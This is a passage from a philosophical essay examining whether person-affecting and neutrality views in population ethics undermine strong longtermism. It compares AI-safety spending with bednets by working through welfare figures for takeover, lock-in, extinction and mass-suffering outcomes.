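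Wilkinson extends most of these results to futures with larger populations by assuming one further principle about adding very well-off people. The results do not show that any real grant resembles these options. A welfare level of 9,000 may be impossible, and the results require only that some conceivable future would be good enough.

### What a narrow theorist can answer

Heyd can reject Same-Number Comparability, since his view already makes most outcomes incomparable. He can therefore accept Wilkinson's third result without giving up anything new. But his view still implies that bednets do not make the world better.

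The repaired narrow view, which compares two outcomes only by how they affect the people in both, has a different problem because its ranking is circular. It ranks Great Present above Great Future because of Ada, Great Future above the third outcome because of Dee, and the third outcome above Great Present because of Ben. Some philosophers reject transitivity for other reasons and could accept this, but they would need to explain what to choose when all three outcomes are available, since each is worse than one of the others. This circularity is a better argument against narrow views than the one in Greaves and MacAskill's footnote.

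Narrow theorists can also stop ranking outcomes. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a person-affecting view that concerns which acts are wrong and makes no claim about which outcomes are better. On his view, whether an act is wrong depends on what particular people could say for or against it from their own points of view. Someone who holds such a view can accept everything Wilkinson proves about betterness and still ask whether we have a duty to bring about the better future.

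### From better to obligatory

Deontic strong longtermism turns the two clauses of the axiological thesis into claims about what we ought to choose. Greaves and MacAskill derive it from the axiological thesis with an argument about stakes:

1. We ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint forbids it, and the personal prerogatives against it are comparatively minor.
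2. Today's most important decisions meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions we ought to choose a near-best option.

A side-constraint is a limit on what we may do for the sake of good results, such as a ban on torture, and a prerogative is a permission to favour our own interests. Premise 1 allows both to be absolute in some cases. Greaves and MacAskill support it by pointing out that most people think Kant was wrong to forbid a lie that would save a friend's life, and that in wartime we expect people to give up comforts and even accept danger. Premise 2 is plausible for someone choosing between charities, since giving to one rather than another violates nobody's rights and need not cost the donor any more.

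In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen grants the axiological thesis but doubts that any such duty follows. He was responding to the 2019 version, in which high stakes tend to override constraints and prerogatives in general. One of his counterexamples comes from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and we can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think we should save him no matter how many viewers there are, even if their combined enjoyment is worth more than his relief.

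Mogensen does not think this settles the matter, because a small chance of saving a life is not trivial in the way an hour of football is. If we had to choose between saving one identified patient and vaccinating billions of people against a disease, it would be absurd to insist on saving the patient. His main objection comes from the non-identity problem. In one example, Hiroko can conceive a child now who will be born blind, or wait a year and have a different child who will be sighted. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare and agrees that it would be better if she waited, but he doubts that she is morally required to.

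Hiroko may have the blind child if the alternative is no child, and she may have no child if the alternative is a sighted one. It would therefore be surprising if she were not allowed to have the blind child when the alternative is a sighted one. Permissions do not always combine in this way, so Mogensen claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. He adds that if she may make this choice once, she may make it repeatedly, until the difference in value is as large as we like. This step is questionable, because someone may be allowed to take a cup of water from a shared reservoir but not to drain it cup by cup, although draining the reservoir has victims.

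Mogensen uses a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert to explain how so much value could fail to create a duty. Some reasons strongly justify an act but only weakly require it. For example, we may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to ourselves, but we may also stay at home and play video games instead of taking that risk. Mogensen suggests that the value of creating a good life can justify an act but never require it. Southan says this implies that a better far future might even justify neglecting our duties to people alive now, but we would not have to pursue it.

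The objection has a limit that matters for the AI examples. The version Mogensen develops furthest respects the procreation asymmetry, so it does require us to avoid creating bad lives. He also expects most improvements to the far future to replace people who are well off with people who are even better off. That may be true of the world-government example, in which lives improve by 0.1%, but not of preventing a permanent tyranny with miserable subjects.

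### Climate change

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the non-identity objection would prove too much. Governments clearly ought to take significant action on climate change. Yet almost all of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If better lives for a different set of people cannot create duties, concern for welfare may give us no duty to limit climate change, which Greaves and MacAskill regard as plainly false.

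The reply is too quick if climate duties have other grounds, and there are several. Some of the damage will affect people who are already alive, including children who will live to see 2100. Harm to them is enough to ground some duty, though probably a weaker one than most people believe we have, because it leaves out most of the damage.

Pummer offers another ground that applies much more widely. He imagines a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the eight billion people now alive but, from two centuries on, results in trillions of different people with much higher welfare. On his view, people can complain about the suffering in their lives even if those lives are worth living. Someone with 60 happy years and six months of suffering can complain about the six months. So if carrying on as usual would create lives with more suffering than those under the policy, we can have a duty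 to adopt the policy, even though it benefits none of the future people.

A critic who explains climate duties in this way also accepts a reason to prevent cruel regimes in the far future, because the people living under them would have the same kind of complaint. Meacham's matching has a similar result because it counts the shortfall in every future life. The climate reply therefore raises a problem for the critic, since an explanation based on people now alive makes the duty weaker than it seems, while one that covers later generations also supports part of the longtermist case.

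It does not establish premise 1, however. In Pummer's climate case, people alive today become slightly worse off, whereas $1 billion spent on AI work for the sake of the far future could instead have bought bednets that saved 250,000 people from malaria. Greaves and MacAskill use voting and fighting in a war as examples of duties that rest on tiny expected benefits to each of many people, but they concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified lives. We could have a duty to accept higher energy prices for the sake of people who do not yet exist without having a duty to put them ahead of people who will otherwise die.

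## Different numbers: neutrality about extra lives and the case for AI safety

In their reply, Greaves and MacAskill compare futures with roughly the same number of people, but the numbers might not match. A dictator might keep humanity on one planet when a free civilisation would have settled thousands. An AI that has seized power might run a workforce of trillions, or no conscious workforce at all. Greaves and MacAskill expect very large populations in their AI scenarios, but such populations could still differ by a factor of a hundred, as 10¹² and 10¹⁴ do.

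### Setiya's objection

The philosopher Kieran Setiya questions the arithmetic of the extinction argument in *The New Moral Mathematics*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. On that arithmetic, cutting the risk of premature extinction by one in a million is better than saving a million people today.

Setiya thinks this calculation rests on a mistake if neutrality is right, because extra good lives do not in themselves make the world better. He still thinks the future matters, and writes that we should care about "making the lives of those who will exist better" (quoted in Steele 2022, *Neutrality about creating good lives*). He also lists the lock-in of values among the risks that we may be neglecting, though he thinks the right response is much closer to common sense than MacAskill thinks it is.

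Setiya can therefore accept the reply when the same number of people will live either way. When the numbers differ, he needs a rule for comparing the populations, and neutrality makes one hard to find.

### Greedy neutrality

John Broome calls neutrality "greedy" when it makes worlds with and without an extra person incomparable, because gains and losses to everyone else can then fail to make one world better or worse than the other. Steele explains why with an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Each outcome below lists the welfare of three people, with a dash for someone who never exists.

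Adding a third person at welfare 1 to (3,4,–) gives (3,4,1), which by neutrality is not worse. But (3,3,3) is better than (3,4,1), since it has a higher total and no inequality, so (3,3,3) is not worse than (3,4,–) either. Yet the second person's welfare has dropped from 4 to 3, and the only thing to set against this loss is the third person's existence, which was supposed to be neutral.

Gains disappear in the same way. If we start with (3,3,–) and add the third person at welfare 3, neutrality implies that (3,3,3) is not better than (3,3,–). Since (3,4,1) is worse than (3,3,3), it is not better than (3,3,–) either, even though the second person has gained a unit of welfare and nobody has lost any.

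Broome applied this to climate change. Global warming will probably have a large effect on the size of the population. If that effect is neutral, it will probably make warming neutral overall despite the harm, and we would have to conclude that warming is not bad. By the same reasoning, we could not call a permanent dictatorship bad if it changed the size of the population.

Steele thinks Broome's version is greedier than it needs to be. If we rank populations of equal size by total welfare, extra lives offset a loss to present people only when those lives contain enough total welfare to make up for it. Still, enough barely good lives can offset any loss to present people, and even excellent extra lives can offset any gain to present people.

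This is a problem for one of Setiya's own examples. He compares world peace, the death of 99% of humanity, and extinction, and objects that longtermists see the step from 99% to extinction as a much larger loss than the step from peace to 99%. Neutrality removes that larger loss, but Steele points out that it plausibly also makes world peace and extinction incomparable, even though peace would be an enormous gain for everyone now alive.

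She concludes that neutrality does not let us avoid longtermism, and that critics should challenge the factual assumptions instead. However, if extra lives merely offset a sacrifice, the sacrifice is permissible but not required, whereas strong longtermism claims that we ought to make it. Greedy neutrality is more damaging as a theory of how to help people now, because distributing bednets also changes how many people will ever live.

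### How equal do the numbers have to be?

Suppose a good future has 10¹⁴ people at welfare 8, and a dictatorship has one person fewer, with everyone at welfare 2. Neutrality implies that adding one person at welfare 10¹⁵ would not make the dictatorship better. But the enlarged dictatorship would have as many people as the good future and a higher total welfare, so it would be better than the good future. If the good future were better than the original dictatorship, the enlarged dictatorship would be too, which contradicts neutrality. So a one-person difference in population is enough to stop the good future from being better than the original dictatorship.

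A defender of neutrality can avoid this by putting an upper limit on the welfare levels that count as neutral. Steele describes Rabinowicz's theory as a version of the total view with a neutral range. On such a theory, we subtract a level in the range from each person's welfare and then add up the results. One outcome is better than another only if it has the higher total for every level in the range.

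Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10. At level 0, the good future scores higher unless the dictatorship has at least 4 × 10¹⁴ people. At level 10, each person in the good future counts as −2 and each subject of the dictatorship as −8, so the good future scores higher only if the dictatorship has more than 2.5 × 10¹³ people. The good future is therefore better as long as the dictatorship's population is between a quarter and four times the good future's. On these figures, the reply works even if the populations differ quite a lot, though the margins depend on the welfare levels and on where the range ends.

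Ralf Bader's theory has no such margin. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes it as ranking populations of the same size by total welfare and treating populations of different sizes as incomparable. Over a million years, two policies would almost certainly lead to different numbers of people, so if Bader is right, the reply fails in practice. But like Heyd's theory, Bader's can't support a critic who wants us to help people now, because bednets also change the size of the population.

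### Thomas's theory

Thomas's approach is more promising. He builds several theories around the procreation asymmetry, and in his 2019 talk he sketches the type he thinks is probably the most popular. It is a wide view, and it is also "hard", meaning that we must not create good lives if doing so makes people who exist independently of our choice any worse off.

The theory divides people into necessary people, who exist whichever of two options we choose, and contingent people, who exist under only one of them. To choose between the options, we add up three terms:

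1. The difference in total welfare for the necessary people.
2. The difference in total welfare for the contingent people, counting only as many on each side as the smaller group contains.
3. The welfare of the excess people in the larger group, but only if their lives are bad.

No particular individuals in the larger group are the excess people, so we have to split the group's total welfare between the excess people and the rest. The natural way is to split it in proportion to their numbers, which amounts to treating everyone in the group as having the group's average welfare.

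The good future has 10¹⁴ lives at welfare 8. If an AI takes over instead and 10¹⁴ beings live at welfare 2, the difference is 6 × 10¹⁴ units. If only 10¹² beings live at that level, the difference is 6 × 10¹², because neutrality gives no weight to the other 99 trillion lives in the good future. If there are no sentient beings after the takeover, the difference is zero, apart from the effect on people now alive.

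So on this theory, the smaller of the two populations limits what is at stake, unless the excess lives are bad. A wide theorist cannot use Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives if the bad alternative is a dictatorship confined to Earth. But the limit may not matter much, because the smaller gain, 6 × 10¹², is still nearly a hundred times what eight billion people would lose if they all lost lives at welfare 8.

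The theory also avoids greediness. It favours (3,4,–) over (3,3,3), because the second person would otherwise lose a unit, and it favours (3,4,1) over (3,3,–), because she would gain one. But it violates transitivity. We ought to choose (3,3,3) over (3,4,1), and (3,4,1) over (3,3,–), but when choosing between (3,3,3) and (3,3,–), we may choose either.

### Choices under risk

Most person-affecting views don't cover risk, but Thomas uses three principles to extend his theories to it. The principles are roughly as follows. First, all that matters from each person's point of view is the probability of getting each combination of welfare levels from the available options. Second, in each possible state of the world, it matters how many people get each combination, but not who they are. Third, multiplying the number of people who get each combination by the same factor makes no difference. Thomas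 proves that, given these principles, what a theory implies about choices without risk determines what it implies about risky ones. The wide, hard theory keeps the same three terms but uses expected numbers and expected welfare instead of actual ones.

A person-affecting reader can use this to compare AI spending with bednets. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. If averting the catastrophe replaces a takeover future of 10¹⁴ beings at welfare 2 with the good future, the expected gain is 6 × 10⁹ units. The same money spent on bednets saves 250,000 people, a gain of 2 million units if each life is at welfare 8, so the AI work does 3,000 times as much good. With 10¹² beings after the takeover, it does about 30 times as much, provided that the good future is already likely. If only 1% of the catastrophes it prevents are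 of this populated kind, these multiples fall to 30 and 0.3. Whether strong longtermism is true on this theory can therefore depend on how many beings the bad future contains.

Thomas notes that when the outcomes are certain, the asymmetry permits us to choose a future with no people over one with 10²⁰ flourishing lives, though he allows that we might have other reasons to keep humanity going. But under risk, the expected average welfare of future people matters in his theory, and preventing extinction can change it.

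Suppose there is an 80% chance of the good future, a 10% chance of a dictatorship with 10¹⁴ people at welfare 2, and a 10% chance of extinction. The expected future people then have an average welfare of 7.33. Moving one percentage point of probability from dictatorship to the good future is worth 6 × 10¹² units. Moving a point from extinction to the good future is worth about a ninth as much, because it raises the average only slightly. Moving a point from extinction to dictatorship lowers the average and counts as a loss of about 5.3 × 10¹² units, far more than present people would gain by surviving. On this way of counting, we ought to let humanity die out rather than live under a dictator, even though everyone under the dictator would have a life worth living.

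That is hard to believe. Thomas discusses a smaller case with the same structure. We can create Eve at welfare 10 only if a coin lands heads, or at welfare 9 however it lands. Given his principles, a hard theorist has to choose the first option, though it gives Eve only about half the chance of existing. Soft theories permit either option, because on these theories good lives can justify some costs even though we never have to create such lives. Thomas does not decide between hard and soft theories.

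But a soft theory weakens another part of the reply. A typical soft theory permits us to create extra good lives, even if this is somewhat worse for others, as long as total welfare does not fall. If a dictatorship would have more than 4 × 10¹⁴ people at welfare 2, its total welfare would be higher than the good future's, and a theory that is both wide and soft may permit us to choose it.

### Choices with more than two options

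Because the relation "ought to choose over" is not transitive, it can form a cycle. One of Thomas's examples has three possible outcomes. Adam lives alone at welfare 100, he lives with Eve and Cain and all three are at 105, or he is at 95 and the other two are at 125. We ought to choose 105 for everyone over Adam alone, since Adam gains. We ought to choose the unequal outcome over 105 for everyone, since the same people exist and their total welfare is higher. But we ought to choose Adam alone over the unequal outcome, since Adam would lose 5 units and we have no duty to create Eve and Cain.

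Thomas borrows a solution, the "beatpath" rule, from elections, where majorities can form similar circles. The rule excludes an option if a chain of reasons leads from it to another option and no equally strong chain leads back. In Adam's case, the reason to prefer the unequal outcome to 105 for everyone is much stronger than the other two reasons, so the rule excludes 105 for everyone and permits the others.

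Thomas accepts that "better than" is transitive, so he presents his theory as an account of what we ought to choose rather than a ranking of outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill's axiological thesis, however, depends on which options are near-best overall. Someone who follows Thomas can therefore support their deontic thesis directly, but not by way of the axiological one.

### AI outcomes compared

The table compares five AI outcomes with the good future of 10¹⁴ lives at welfare 8, leaving out people now alive. The narrow view here includes the asymmetry, so it counts bad lives. The last column uses the neutral range of 0 to 10.

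| AI outcome | Total view | Wide, hard view | Narrow view | Neutral range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, no sentient successor | 8 × 10¹⁴ lost | 0 | 0 | Incomparable |
| Takeover, 10¹² sentient AIs at 2 | 7.98 × 10¹⁴ lost | 6 × 10¹² lost | 0 | Incomparable |
| Takeover, 10¹⁵ sentient AIs at 2 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ gained | 6 × 10¹⁴ lost | 0 | Incomparable |
| Authoritarian lock-in, 10¹⁴ people at 2 | 6 × 10¹⁴ lost | 6 × 10¹⁴ lost | 0 | Worse |
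| Mass suffering, 10¹⁴ beings at −10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ lost | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ lost | 10¹⁵ lost | Worse |

The takeover with 10¹⁵ AIs challenges the claim that improving future lives is robust across axiologies. An AI ruler that wants the largest possible workforce might create so many beings with barely good lives that the total view favours the takeover, while the wide view still counts it as a disaster. Greaves and MacAskill's reasons for expecting a large workforce support their reply up to a point, but then begin to undermine the agreement between the two views that the reply relies on.

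Only mass suffering counts as worse in every column. The table would be different on a harm-minimising theory such as Meacham's, where extinction can rank above the good future. Thomas illustrates this with a choice between creating nobody and creating Eve and Cain at welfare 10 and Abel at −1. Abel is the only person harmed, so on this theory we should create nobody. Meacham accepts that this looks problematic and suggests that other moral considerations might override it. In Thomas's own theories, good lives can make up for bad ones that come with them, though they cannot create a duty.

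### Which AI work gains priority

Work that only prevents extinction loses most of its far-future value on the wide view and all of it on the narrow view. Work against lock-in keeps its full value on the wide view if the population under the regime would be large, but on the narrow view it matters only if the regime would make people's lives bad. This gives a wide theorist a reason to put measures against the concentration of power ahead of research that only prevents extinction. Technical safety research is harder to classify, because the same technique might prevent both an empty world and a world of suffering machines.

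The welfare of digital minds also becomes a higher priority, if such minds can be conscious. Suppose 10¹⁴ digital workers will exist whatever rules a society adopts, with an average welfare of −1 under lax rules and 3 under strict ones. Strict rules are worth 4 × 10¹⁴ units on the wide view, and still worth 10¹⁴ on the narrow view if they change which workers exist. An otherwise free and prosperous society might treat its digital workers badly, so strict rules could produce this gain even where there is no takeover or dictator.

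A wide theorist should also give more weight than someone who holds the total view to improving the futures in which we survive, the project of MacAskill's *Better Futures*. She should extend that project to misaligned takeover, which MacAskill groups with extinction, because we could improve the lives of the vast numbers of conscious beings that a takeover might leave badly off.

### The case from people now alive

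A separate argument for AI safety does not depend on future people. If the AI catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation, about a third as many as bednets save for the same $1 billion. This estimate uses Greaves and MacAskill's conservative 0.1% risk of catastrophe. At 1%, the low end of the expert range, the same proportional reduction saves 800,000 people, over three times as many as bednets. Someone who rejects longtermism could still have good reason to fund AI safety.

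Advanced AI could also greatly extend the lives of people now alive. Most of their welfare might then lie more than a century away, so the far future would matter even on the narrowest person-affecting view. This does not by itself favour AI safety over bednets, however, because a child saved from malaria could also live to benefit from the extension.

If minds can be copied, the number of necessary people becomes uncertain. Suppose technicians could scan a living person's brain and run many copies, each of which counted as a continuation of that person. Eight billion existing people could then become trillions, and the usual longtermist arguments would apply to them without appealing to new people. If copying instead ends one person's life and creates others, it makes little difference to the person-affecting objection. Thornley uses such cases to argue that person-affecting views either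 bring back the problems they were meant to avoid or are not very person-affecting.

But concern for people now alive can also favour speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and launching kills everyone with probability *x*, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

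Waiting is usually better than never launching, and Bostrom's model weighs the safety gained during a delay against the deaths that occur in the meantime. In the basic version, if the initial risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. At an initial risk of 50%, it is a little over nine years. He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence and then slow down before fully deploying it, because a pause is most useful when they can test the system itself.

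Bostrom says no particular policy follows from the model, which leaves out future generations and digital minds. Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Including future people in the calculation changes the result considerably, even on Thomas's theory. About 62 million people die each year, so at welfare 8 per life, a year's delay loses around 5 × 10⁸ units. Replacing the 10¹⁴-person dictatorship with the good future gains 6 × 10¹⁴ units, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes that dictatorship less likely by about one in a million. If each death is twenty times as bad because the person would have lived for 1,400 years, the required reduction is about one in 60,000. However, Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause might instead push the world towards totalitarianism.
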